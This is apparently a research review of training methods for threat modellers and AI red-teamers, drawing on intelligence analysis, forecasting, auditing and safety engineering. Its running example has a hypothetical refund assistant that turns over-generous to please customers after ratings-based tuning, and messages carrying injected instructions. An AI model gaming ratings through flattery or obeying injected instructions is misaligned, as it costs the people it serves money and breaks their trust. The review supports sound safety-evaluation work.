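Two independent lists can also give a rough idea of how many threats both people missed. Suppose one learner finds 12 valid threats, another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second learner found half of the first one's threats. If she also found about half of all valid threats, the total is about 10 / 0.5 = 20. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about four are missing. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

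The method assumes that all threats are equally easy to find and that learners search independently. Classmates' lists usually overlap more than independent searches would, so the estimate tends to be too low. Still, an estimate of "at least four more" threats is a better guide to whether to keep looking than a learner's feeling of having run out of ideas.

Trainers can also plant faults, as in the auditing games for AI models. The organisers of the cyber defence exercise did this too, leaving particular weaknesses in the network for the attackers to use. Planted faults come closest to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because learners can practise on many systems and find out the same day what they missed. However, there is little evidence that people learn from them, because the Czech study measured only use and reactions.

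## Training and structured techniques for intelligence analysts and forecasters

Much like threat modellers, intelligence analysts have to work out what an adversary is doing, or may do next, from evidence that is incomplete and sometimes deliberately misleading. Their agencies have taught structured techniques for decades, at first as optional aids. After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion, a 2004 American law made such techniques compulsory, and other countries made similar reforms. Agencies adopted most of the techniques because they looked sensible, and researchers have tested very few of them.

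### The analysis of competing hypotheses

One of the best-known techniques is the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH. Richards Heuer, who developed training methods for American analysts, designed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, set out eight steps:

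1. List all the possible explanations, worded so that only one can be true.
2. List the relevant evidence, including the absence of things one would expect to see.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. Rate each piece as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation, or as not applicable.
4. Delete evidence that doesn't help to separate the explanations, and reconsider the list of explanations.
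5. Add up the inconsistent ratings in each column. The explanation with the lowest total is the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a crucial piece of evidence were wrong.
7. Report the conclusion and the reasons for rejecting the alternatives.
8. List future events that would support or undermine the conclusion.

Suppose the shop's refund bill doubles in a month, and the staff want to know the main cause. In their matrix, C means consistent, I means inconsistent (one point) and II means highly inconsistent (two points):

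| Evidence | Fraud by outsiders | Double payments | Over-generous assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund bill doubled | C | C | C |
| Nearly all the money went to customers with genuine orders | I | C | C |
| Hardly any order had two refunds | C | II | C |
| The rise began just after the developer adjusted the assistant | I | I | C |
| Some messages contained instructions to the assistant | C | I | I |
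| Inconsistency score | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The staff can delete the first row, because it fits every explanation. The over-generous assistant has the lowest score, so it is the most likely cause. But if someone has misread the date of the adjustment and the staff have to delete the fourth row, the scores become 1, 3 and 1, and fraud is just as likely. The staff should check that date first.

The rule in step 5 is unusual because analysts who follow it ignore all the evidence in favour of an explanation. This is partly sensible, since a fact can fit several explanations, as the doubled bill does, while a contradiction narrows the choice. However, few facts rule an explanation out. Suppose explanation A fits four facts very well but strongly conflicts with a fifth, while explanation B has almost nothing to do with the first four and mildly conflicts with the fifth. Under ACH, B would rank higher,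 with one point against it to A's two.

ACH also gives no guidance on base rates, which are how common each explanation is to begin with. If double payments caused nine out of ten such jumps at similar shops, the staff should be slower to dismiss that explanation.

### What trained analysts did with it

Dhami and colleagues tested ACH on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, had half a day of ACH training before the test, and the others had it afterwards.

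The analysts had to judge which of four imaginary tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe and how common each of 12 characteristics was in it, such as speaking a certain language. If the characteristics are independent of one another, the man had a 46 per cent chance of belonging to the Conda tribe, which made it the right answer. The researchers then went through the analysts' written work:

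| What the analysts did | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which evidence best separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Scored the evidence consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
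| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Some totals in the last column are lower because the researchers couldn't assess every untrained analyst on every measure.

The training led people to leave out less evidence, and many more of them questioned their assumptions. But they were no better at finding the correct answer, and neither group did much better than guessing, which would be right one time in four.

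Neglecting tribe sizes probably caused some of the errors. An analyst who ignored the sizes but otherwise calculated perfectly would have chosen the Acanda tribe, which was the least likely answer because only 5 per cent of the population belonged to it.

Most of the trained analysts also disregarded the method's central rule, which is to rely on inconsistent evidence alone. Only five followed it, while 19 counted evidence on both sides. Dhami and colleagues think the analysts' own approach has an advantage because it doesn't discard relevant information. The last step of ACH, like the test field in a threat model, should make people say what would prove them wrong. Seven of the 25 analysts listed no future signs. The other 18 listed 68 in total, of which 19 would count against their conclusion.

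The same 50 analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. The four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but their sum averaged 154 per cent in the untrained group and 177 per cent in the trained group. The trained analysts' estimates were off by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trained analysts were much better at rating how useful each piece of evidence was, but they did not combine the evidence into more accurate probabilities, and those who rated usefulness best were no more accurate than the rest.

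Simple arithmetic helped more than the training did. Rescaling each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaging all 50 sets cut the error by 61 per cent. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three people. Averaging random numbers reduced the error about as much, but only averaging the analysts' probabilities made the order of the tribes more accurate. An organisation that wants a probability for a threat could therefore ask three people separately and average their answers.

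Other experiments have given ACH little more support. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports a study of 24 people in which ACH reduced confirmation bias only in those without experience as analysts. The experienced analysts had shown less bias to begin with. This result is mildly encouraging for people who teach beginners, but the study needs repeating because it had so few participants.

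Another experiment used the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office teaches to Britain's intelligence agencies, with a case adapted from the pre-war intelligence on Iraq's weapons. ACH made no significant difference to how many people showed confirmation bias, or to how many gave too much weight to evidence because of when they saw it. The groups were fairly small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. People's trust in a piece of information depended most on the chance that its source was lying, and this version of ACH offered no guidance on that.

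Defenders of ACH can fairly object that the tribe task was artificial, since real analysts don't receive exact percentages or a complete list of explanations. Dhami and colleagues answer that a method which fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. That is a good answer for weighing evidence, but much weaker for the first step, in which analysts come up with explanations, because the test supplied all four. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether ACH would help people come up with possibilities, which is the part of threat modelling they find hardest.

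### Reasoning that others can check

Another defence of structured techniques is that they let others inspect the reasoning, whether or not they make it more accurate. With the matrix, a manager can see that the conclusion "the assistant has become too generous" depends on one date, which the conclusion alone would not reveal. An AI auditor would benefit in the same way from a developer's threat model that lists its assumptions.

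A written matrix lets others check an analyst's reasoning only if the analyst actually used it to reach the conclusion. Nine of the 25 trained analysts reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix, so anyone who inspected the matrix would have been checking the wrong reasoning. Analysts may also mean different things by "inconsistent" and "highly inconsistent", and a reader can't tell this from the ratings. A matrix with every cell filled in can also look complete when something is missing from it. Safety engineers have the same problem with fault trees, which are diagrams of how a system could fail.

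*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), a study by the American research organisation RAND, found that U.S. intelligence agencies were using structured techniques more but didn't systematically evaluate them. In a pilot study, reports that used the techniques generally covered a broader range of possible outcomes than other reports did. That is encouraging for threat modelling, where breadth matters a great deal, but the techniques may not be the reason, because analysts may have saved them for broader questions. Some reports also didn't make clear their key assumptions or the logic behind the technique.

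They recommended reviewing more reports, interviewing the people who write and read them, and running controlled experiments under realistic conditions. They could also have asked how many analysts use the techniques. In a survey of 80 analysts at one American agency, about a third said they never used them.

### How tightly a template should bind

The amount of structure people have to follow can affect how well they reason. *Flexible versus structured support for reasoning* (Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues, 2021) compared people working in a web application without help, with a technique that had a fixed order of steps, or with a more flexible technique called TRACE. The flexible technique led to better reasoning than either of the others.

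This fits with the medical device experts who moved around a system in whatever order suited them, and with the trained analysts who dropped the part of ACH that made least sense to them. But the result is not evidence of greater accuracy, because well-argued reasoning can still lead to a wrong answer. TRACE and the fixed technique may also have differed in ways other than flexibility.

The result supports a threat model template that requires certain content but leaves the order open. Every threat to the refund assistant would need a path, an assumption and a test before anyone accepted it, but someone who first thinks of a safeguard, such as the £100 limit, could start there and work back to the threat. Beginners may still want a suggested order.

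### Training forecasters

Forecasters are often scored against what happened, but intelligence analysts rarely are. For four years, the American intelligence community sponsored tournaments in which people estimated the probability of political events around the world. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes how the winner, the Good Judgment Project, beat the simple average of the crowd's forecasts. The project trained forecasters, had them work in teams and prediction markets, grouped the best performers into elite teams, and refined the formulas that combined their forecasts.

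The project's victory therefore can't be credited to training alone. But the project randomly assigned some forecasters to training and left others untrained, so the researchers could measure the effect of training separately.

According to Collins, in *Better forecasting*, people were trained in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The training took less than an hour a year. Scenario training taught them to explore assumptions, identify what drives events, consider the best and worst cases, and make sure their probabilities added up to 100 per cent. Training in probabilistic reasoning included starting from a base rate, such as how often leaders in a similar position have lost power. Agencies had already taught analysts to question assumptions, but analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) does not cover base rates.

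The tournaments used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 means that it didn't. In the simplest version, a forecaster who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores

(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens

(0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25, so moving away from 50 per cent improves people's scores only if they are right often enough.

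*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that training consistently improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent compared with no training. If untrained forecasters averaged 0.200, trained ones would average between 0.178 and 0.188. The gain is small but impressive for an hour of training, and it appeared in a contest where nobody could know the answers in advance.

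Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that training improved forecasters' calibration and resolution, as did working in teams and being placed on elite teams. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. They have good resolution if they give clearly higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

It is less clear how long the benefit of one session lasts. The gain appeared throughout the four years, but people had new training each year. They also kept making forecasts and seeing the results, which most people who take a one-day course in threat modelling won't do.

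Comparing these results with those for ACH is a little unfair, because an experiment with 50 analysts and one question would almost certainly miss an improvement of 6 to 11 per cent. The tournaments could detect it only because many people answered many questions. Still, the forecasting training has passed a demanding test, which ACH has not done in any study.

### Why threat models are harder to score

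In a forecasting tournament, the organisers write questions that each have a deadline and a definite answer, such as whether a certain president will leave office by 31 December. By January everyone knows the answer, and the organisers can compare all the forecasters on the same question.

Threat modellers have to write their own questions as well as answer them, and they may leave out the most important one. Forecasters don't face this risk, because the organisers choose which events to ask about. Threats also have no deadline, which makes a threat model harder to check than a forecast. A forecast that a president will still be in office on 31 December can be scored on that date, but a year without fraud is much weaker evidence about whether the threat of fraud was real.

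Trainers can still use the method for one part of the task. Learners could write down the probability that each threat's test will succeed before they run it. Suppose a learner gives a 90 per cent chance that the assistant will pay at least one of 50 invalid claims, a 70 per cent chance that it will pay one order twice, and a 20 per cent chance that it will reveal another customer's address. If only the first happens, the Brier scores are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, with an average of 0.18. The learner can see that the forecast about double payments was the main mistake.

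Scoring their predictions would give red-teamers quick, repeated feedback on whether they can tell a real weakness from an imaginary one. It wouldn't help them find threats they hadn't thought of. Trainers would need to set some of the questions themselves, or learners could improve their scores by predicting only the obvious.

### The premortem

Klein's premortem is meant to find overlooked dangers by having a team imagine that its plan has failed and explain why. It is not clear whether the exercise improves the quality of the reasons people give or only increases their number.

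A passage quoted in Collins's *The premortem* credits 1989 research by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington with finding that people become 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes when they imagine that the event has already happened. This claim is often repeated, but Kahneman and Klein's more modest reading, that people think of more criticisms, is safer. To judge whether the reasons are correct, researchers would need to know why the event happened, which they can't know while it is still imaginary.

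Suppose a team using an ordinary review lists 10 reasons why the refund assistant might fail, and 5 of them are valid. A premortem that produces 30 per cent more reasons would give the team 13. The exercise is very useful if all three extra reasons are valid, but if none of them is, the team has found no new dangers and its precision has fallen from 0.50 to 0.38.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem directly in 2010. According to Collins, 178 university students each used one of five methods to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Students who did a premortem, imagining that the plan had failed, lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed its pros and cons or only its cons. When the students then came up with solutions, the premortem group also regained the most confidence.

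Lower confidence is useful if people were too sure of themselves, as the students at Leuven seem to have been, but harmful if the plan was good. The experiment measured how people felt about the plan, not whether they had found its real weaknesses. The recovery in confidence is also a reason for caution, because writing down a remedy can make people feel safer before anyone has checked that it works.

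In *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023), 68 people on ten teams carried out premortems early in a year-long project. Teams listed an average of 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent it. One of their main worries was that the games were too complex, yet few teams simplified their designs, which shows that people can clearly identify a risk without acting on it. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the teams would have listed fewer reasons without the exercise.

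Researchers could use incidents with known causes, as trainers can in a review, to test whether premortems produce better reasons or just more of them. Before participants learned what had happened, a randomly chosen half would do a premortem and the rest would list risks in the ordinary way. Researchers could then compare how often each group named the real cause and how many invalid reasons each group gave.

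## Training and checklists for financial auditors and safety engineers

Financial auditors judge whether a company's accounts are accurate. They have to list possible errors and frauds before they know whether the accounts contain any. Researchers can give auditors a case whose cause the researchers already know, then check whether the auditors' list includes it, which is hard to do with a premortem. Safety engineers make similar lists for cars, reactors and other machines.

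### A profit that needs explaining

Much of the research on training auditors concerns analytical procedures, in which an auditor predicts a figure, compares it with the one in the accounts and looks for the cause of any difference. Suppose a lamp shop usually keeps 40 per cent of its sales revenue after paying for the lamps. This year it reports sales of £1,000,000 and a margin of 45 per cent. It works out the cost of the lamps it sold from its opening stock, purchases and closing stock:

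cost = £100,000 + £600,000 − £150,000 = £550,000

margin = (£1,000,000 − £550,000) / £1,000,000 = 45 per cent

If the shop has counted £50,000 of lamps that don't exist, the true cost is £600,000 and the margin is the usual 40 per cent. Counting a £50,000 delivery as stock without recording the purchase would have the same effect, as would inventing about £83,000 of sales. The shop may also have raised its prices or found a cheaper supplier.

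The shop's stock also grew by half during the year. Lamps that exist only in the records or an unrecorded delivery would explain this, but invented sales would not. To find out which happened, the auditor can count the lamps and ask suppliers for their bills.

Like auditors, threat modellers have to come up with possibilities, discard some and test the rest. But an auditor starts with an unusual figure to explain, while someone analysing a new AI system often has no such clue.

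### Which combinations of teaching work

Bonner and Walker (1994), in *The Effects of Instruction and Experience on the Acquisition of Auditing Knowledge*, compared combinations of instruction, practice and feedback for teaching this kind of ratio analysis. They distinguished "how-to rules" from "understanding rules". For the lamp shop, a how-to rule might be "Divide profit by sales and compare the result with last year's". An understanding rule might be "Overstated stock lowers the cost of sales, so it raises the margin".

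| Instruction | Practice and feedback | Did learners gain knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Either kind | No practice | No |
| Either kind | Practice without feedback | No |
| How-to rules | Practice with outcome feedback | No |
| Understanding rules | Practice with outcome feedback | Yes |
| Either kind | Practice with explanatory feedback | Yes |

The fourth row matters most to a trainer with little time. Explanatory feedback worked whichever rules people had learned, but it depends on senior staff, who may be unavailable or may explain things wrongly when they're in a hurry. If learners already know why errors change the ratios, telling them the outcome seems to be enough. They can work out why the margin rose once they hear that the lamp shop had imaginary stock, which is hard for someone who knows only the steps of the calculation. According to Bonner and Walker, firms and universities at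 the time mostly taught how-to rules.

Many short courses in threat modelling resemble the first two rows. A facilitator explains the method, the group tries it once, and nobody checks the result. The experiment suggests that such a course may teach very little, even if the group produces a useful threat model.

The fourth row may not apply as well to threat modelling, because a recall score, unlike the outcome of a ratio problem, doesn't give a threat modeller a definite cause to reason back from. An incident with a known cause would give them one, if the trainer had first explained how the parts of AI systems affect one another.

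### Explaining a judgement

Explanatory feedback needn't replace learners' own explanations. Earley (2001), in *Knowledge Acquisition in Auditing*, trained novice auditors to judge property valuations. Her later study, *A Note on The Use of Self-explanation as a Training Tool* (2003), used a task of this kind, in which auditors decide whether a client has chosen a reasonable discount rate, the percentage that converts a building's future income into a present value. If a building will earn £1 million a year indefinitely, its value is that income divided by the rate:

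at 8 per cent: £1,000,000 / 0.08 = £12.5 million

at 10 per cent: £1,000,000 / 0.10 = £10 million

A client that wants its property to look valuable has a reason to pick a low rate. But an auditor can't tell from any single fact whether 8 per cent is too low. That rate might suit a building with a reliable tenant on a long lease but be far too low if the tenant is about to leave. Novices have to learn how to combine such clues.

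In the 2001 experiment, explanatory feedback and self-explanation each improved people's performance on the task, and the two together helped more than either alone. This is reassuring because Schworm and Renkl found that learners explained less for themselves when they were given explanations. The audit task also resembles threat modelling more than school algebra does, since learners had to weigh several clues about a realistic case. The refund assistant's £100 limit, for example, is weaker than it looks because nobody limits the number of refunds. A learner could explain why she thinks a safeguard is adequate, and then compare her reasons with the trainer's.

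*An efficient method for acquiring auditing procedural knowledge* tested worked examples on the same sort of ratio problem that Bonner and Walker used. People improved by studying examples without practising, but the benefit depended on what they already knew about the subject. This partly conflicts with Bonner and Walker's finding that instruction without practice produced no gain. A worked example shows the rules applied to a particular case, so it may supply some of what learners would otherwise get from practice, though it won't help much if they don't know terms such as "closing stock".

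Teaching people categories can help them learn from experience later. Bonner, Libby and Nelson (1997) taught novices to sort accounting errors by the part of the business they came from and by the audit objective they affected. This instruction helped the novices learn how often errors in each category occurred in a later abstract task.

Over a year, for example, a red-teamer might see a duplicate refund from the refund assistant, a double booking and a message that an assistant sent twice. If she has a category for repeated actions, she may notice that the problem is common and look for it in the next system, rather than remember three unrelated accidents. This gives trainers a reason to teach a scheme such as STRIDE, provided its categories also cover accidents, even if learners eventually stop working through it category by category. However, the novices learned frequencies in an artificial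 task, so the experiment can't show that they would find more errors in a real audit.

### Generate first, then eliminate

Junior auditors carry out many analytical procedures but do them less well than managers and partners. Plumlee, Rixom and Rosman (2015), in *Training auditors to perform analytical procedures using metacognitive skills*, tried to narrow this gap by teaching juniors to control the order of their thinking. They would begin with divergent thinking, in which they came up with explanations for unusual evidence. Only then would they move to convergent thinking, in which they evaluated the explanations and eliminated any that weren't feasible. Here is how the sequence might look for the lamp shop and for the refund assistant:

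| Step | Lamp shop | Refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State what needs explaining | The margin rose from 40 to 45 per cent | The shop could lose money |
| Generate explanations without judging them | Imaginary stock; unrecorded delivery; invented sales; higher prices | Fraud; double payments; over-generous refunds; parcels redirected to thieves |
| Evaluate each one against the facts | The price list hasn't changed | The assistant can't change an address |
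| Eliminate those that aren't feasible | Higher prices | Redirected parcels |
| Choose what to pursue | Count the lamps first | Test double payments first |

In the experiment, one group learned both skills, another learned only divergent thinking, and a control group learned neither. Training in divergent thinking alone increased the number and quality of people's explanations. The group that learned both skills did even better at generating explanations, and was more likely to come up with the correct one and choose it.

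Surprisingly, learning to eliminate ideas made people better at generating them. Perhaps they listed ideas more freely because they knew they would remove the silly ones later. Rejecting an explanation can also show what the right one must account for, as the growth in stock did for the lamp shop. Or people who learned both skills may have done better simply because they got more teaching than people who learned one.

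This is some of the most useful evidence for threat modelling because the auditors had to think of the explanations themselves, whereas the British analysts who tested the analysis of competing hypotheses were given all four. It also supports Mead's advice for Security Cards to separate brainstorming ideas from discarding them.

The audit case had one correct explanation, though, so an auditor who finds it can stop. A threat modeller needs to keep every feasible threat, including those that seem unlikely. A course on threat modelling should therefore teach people to remove a threat only if it is infeasible. "The assistant has no way to change an address" is a good reason to remove a threat, while "I doubt anyone would bother" is only a reason to rank it lower.

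Memory aids may also help people generate possible causes. Marley tested two that were meant to help auditors retrieve relevant information, and each helped them both propose and select the true cause of an unexpected change in the accounts. A good prompt can apparently help people think of a cause without making them worse at recognising it.

Experiments like these each cover one step of an audit. An AI auditor assessing a developer's safety claims needs something closer to what accountants call professional scepticism, the habit of questioning what a client tells them. *Research Insights Auditor Professional Skepticism Part III*, a review published by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), found few studies of how training develops this habit.

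### Fraud checklists

American auditing standards have given auditors lists of warning signs of fraud, called red flags. Moyes (2007), in *The Differences In Perceived Level Of Fraud-Detecting Effectiveness Of SAS No. 99*, reports that the list grew from 25 red flags in one standard, SAS No. 82, to 42 in its successor, SAS No. 99. The newer list groups them by incentive (such as a manager's bonus that depends on profits), opportunity (such as a manager's power to approve his own expenses) and attitude.

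Auditors disagree about the value of red-flag lists. Moyes reports that only half of the auditors in a 1989 study by Pincus used red-flag questionnaires, and that only those who used them thought red flags were very effective. In Moyes's own survey, external auditors' ratings of red flags also depended on how much they had used them. Auditors may use red flags because they work, but using them may also build trust in them, so these ratings can't show whether red flags help auditors find fraud.

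Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, measured the performance of 69 auditors on a case based on a fraud that had led to action by the American financial regulator. Some auditors assessed the risk with a standard checklist and others without one. Separately, some planned their tests with a standard audit programme (a ready-made list of procedures) and others from scratch. The researchers compared the plans with a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated.

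In one experiment, auditors who had a checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those who didn't, although the case was fraudulent. Auditors with a standard programme designed less effective tests than those without one, and were no more willing to consult a fraud specialist. The experiment used a single case, so it doesn't show that checklists mislead auditors in general. A fraud with obvious warning signs might have given a different result.

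One explanation is dilution, in which irrelevant information weakens the effect of relevant information. Suppose an auditor ticks three of 25 red flags. The 22 empty boxes can make the company look safe, even if one of the three ticked flags is that the chief executive has lied to the auditors before. Moyes mentions dilution as a danger of long lists. Someone auditing an AI system could make the same mistake with a catalogue of 100 threats, 95 of which don't apply.

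Asare and Wright also found that auditors who rated the risk of fraud higher didn't plan more effective procedures, but were keener to consult specialists. Recognising a danger and knowing how to test for it are different skills, and a person who has only the first should probably ask for help. An AI team could require an outside opinion on any threat that it rates as serious but can't turn into a convincing test.

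*Auditor identification of fraud risk factors and their impact* examined real audits of 202 clients of three large firms after SAS No. 82 took effect. Auditors responded to warning signs by altering their procedures or assigning more experienced staff in about 20 per cent of first-year audits and 31 per cent of second-year audits. These figures don't measure whether the new procedures would have caught a fraud.

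Auditors may get more from red flags if they ask how the flags relate to a particular person's goals. In an experiment reported in *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, a University of Georgia dissertation, some auditors were prompted to connect the red flags and odd figures to the goals of the client's management, and they identified more of the relevant fraud risks. For the lamp shop, the prompt would lead an auditor to connect "stock is high" with "the owner wants a loan" and consider whether the owner invented stock to impress the bank. This resembles filling in the actor and path fields of a threat model, and it gives people a reason to look beyond the list. It works less well for accidents because they don't serve anyone's goals.

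### Fraud brainstorming

SAS No. 99 also introduced a required discussion among audit team members. Auditors call it brainstorming, and it is meant partly to help the team plan its strategy. According to the Journal of Accountancy, auditors gather information about possible fraud, assess the risks in light of the client's controls, and respond to what they find.

Carpenter (2007), in *Audit team brainstorming, fraud risk identification, and fraud risk assessment*, tested audit teams' brainstorming sessions experimentally. The overall number of ideas fell, but teams produced more high-quality ideas about fraud than individual auditors had before the session, and some of these first came up during the discussion. Teams also rated the risk of fraud higher afterwards.

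Ideas that were on nobody's list beforehand are the best sign that discussion helped. A team can be expected to have more good ideas than one member working alone, so it is fairer to compare the team's list with all the members' separate lists combined. If three auditors each have four good ideas, and two of those are common to all three, they have 2 + 3 × 2 = 8 different ideas before the discussion. A team that ends with seven has more than any one member but has lost at least one idea. In a threat modelling session, a facilitator can avoid this loss by collecting everyone's written lists first and then using the discussion to add to them.

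Good brainstorming practice doesn't help when a team leader arrives with well-known preconceptions, according to Shipman's *Study Finds Brainstorming Rules Can Lead to Real-World Success in Business Settings*, a university press release about research on real audits by Brazel, Carpenter and Jenkins. That makes Klein's premortem look risky, because the leader speaks first, although everyone has written down their reasons by then. A facilitator who suspects that people will drop their ideas after hearing the leader can collect the written reasons first.

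### The branches nobody misses

A list can mislead people about what it leaves out. The classic experiment on this uses fault trees, a method from safety engineering. A fault tree branches like an attack-defence tree, but it runs from a failure at the top down to the possible causes. If engineers can estimate how likely each cause is, they can calculate the chance of the failure.

Suppose the top of the tree is "The shop pays a refund today that it doesn't owe". For fraud, a dishonest claim has to arrive, with a probability of 0.5, and the assistant has to accept it, with a probability of 0.1. For a double payment, a customer has to write twice (0.4) while the refund record is out of date (0.25). If all these causes are independent:

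fraud = 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

double payment = 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10

either = 1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 0.145

Now suppose the analyst forgot that the assistant may overpay to please customers, which has a probability of 0.3 on any day. The correct answer is 1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70), or about 0.40. The arithmetic in the first version is correct, but nothing in the tree shows that its result is much too low.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice such gaps. Their tree showed why a car might fail to start, with main branches such as a flat battery or a faulty fuel system and a final branch for "all other problems". One group saw the full tree and estimated how many of 100 imagined failures belonged to each branch. Another group did the same with several main branches removed from the tree.

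The causes missing from the second group's tree still occur, so that group should have counted those cars under "all other problems". In an invented example, if people with the full tree put 40 cars in the branches that the second group couldn't see and 7 in "all other problems", the second group should have put 47 there. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people moved far too few cars to that category. This was true of students and also of garage mechanics, who know very well why cars don't start.

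In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased by the missing branches, but they still didn't fully adjust for them. An experienced red-teamer who reads a developer's threat model is therefore likely to notice some of the gaps and underestimate the rest.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, examined three possible reasons for the error:

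- Availability: people can't easily bring the missing causes to mind.
- Ambiguity: people aren't sure which causes belong under "all other problems".
- Credibility: people assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

The researchers varied how credible the source of the tree seemed and separately recorded which causes people could think of. They found that availability was the main problem.

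That result is another reason for trainers to prefer specific prompts to a warning such as "This catalogue is incomplete." A warning might be enough if credibility were the main explanation, but it won't bring a forgotten cause to mind. The Leuven students had the opposite difficulty, since their catalogue contained the threats they missed.

The omission effect could also explain part of Asare and Wright's result, because an auditor with a checklist may stop looking for signs that aren't on it. They didn't test this, and dilution would lead to the same low ratings. An AI auditor's safest response to either danger is to write their own list before reading the developer's.

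Trainers could turn the experiment into an exercise. Half the class would receive a list of five ways the refund assistant might lose money, plus "everything else", and the other half would receive the same list without two of the five. Everyone would divide 100 imaginary losses among the entries. Comparing answers would show the second half how few losses they had assigned to "everything else" to account for the two missing threats. It is unknown whether people search harder for threats afterwards, but a trainer could test this by giving them a new system to analyse.

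### Starting from parts or from actions

Safety engineers don't always start from a failure and work down. In failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, they start from the parts. For each part, the team asks how it could fail and what would follow, then scores the failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how hard it would be to detect. Many teams multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first:

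| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refund record is out of date | 3 | 6 | 7 | 126 |
| The order lookup reveals customers' bank details | 10 | 1 | 8 | 80 |

Multiplying the scores can rank a nuisance above a disaster, because a severity of 10 may be hundreds of times worse than a severity of 3 but is treated as only a little over three times worse. Learners should therefore look at high severity scores separately, even when the product is small.

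FMEA also has trouble with harm that occurs when every part works as intended. The shop loses money even though the ratings system correctly records that customers like refunds, the adjustment correctly raises the average rating, and the payment tool pays what the assistant requests.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, for problems of this kind. The analyst names the losses to prevent, draws who or what controls each part of the system, and asks how each control action could be unsafe. The last step is to work out what could lead to the unsafe action. For the action "issue a refund", the standard questions would give these results:

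| How the action could be unsafe | Refund assistant |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take it when it should | The assistant refuses a refund that the shop owes |
| The controller takes it when it shouldn't | The assistant pays a claim that the policy excludes |
| The timing or order is wrong | The assistant pays a second claim before the record of the first appears |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Not applicable, because a refund is a single payment |

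None of the questions requires an attacker or a broken part, so they lead easily to the double payment and the over-generous assistant, which STRIDE handles badly. They also bring up the customer who isn't paid what she is owed. The last step introduces a dishonest stranger as one reason the assistant might pay an excluded claim.

But STPA covers only the controllers that the analyst draws. The assistant controls refunds, and the developer controls the assistant by adjusting it to raise its ratings. Someone who leaves the developer out of the diagram can still write "The assistant pays a claim that the policy excludes", but will probably blame it on a fraudster or a simple mistake. They may never think to compare refund rates before and after an adjustment.

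## When a trained skill carries over to a new kind of problem

Researchers usually test trainees on a task much like the one they practised. For example, an auditor who has learned to explain one company's profit margin is then tested on another's. People who test AI systems often have to apply their skills to less familiar problems, because the next system they test may have little in common with those they practised on.

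Psychologists have argued for a century about how often people manage this. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blame the lack of progress on researchers who compared very different kinds of transfer as if they were the same. They describe nine ways in which a new task can differ from the training. The first three concern what people learn, and the other six concern when and where they use it. Here is how each might apply to someone who trained on the refund assistant:

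| Dimension | Near the training | Farther away |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | Checking whether an email can trigger a refund | Asking what a stranger's text can make any system do |
| Performance change | Filling in the same fields faster | Finding kinds of threat that one used to miss |
| Memory demands | The trainer says which method to use | Nobody says that the method applies |
| Knowledge domain | Another shop's refunds | Biology experiments |
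| Physical context | The same classroom | A client's office |
| Temporal context | The same afternoon | A year later |
| Functional context | Another course exercise | A paid audit |
| Social context | Working alone both times | Training alone, then working in a team |
| Modality | A written description both times | A written description, then a live system |

A red-teamer who finishes a course and starts a job may move to the last column in most of these rows at once, even if the employer's product is another refund assistant. Barnett and Ceci think it is misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer, so a trainer who claims that a course transfers should say what it transfers to.

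### Noticing that an old solution fits

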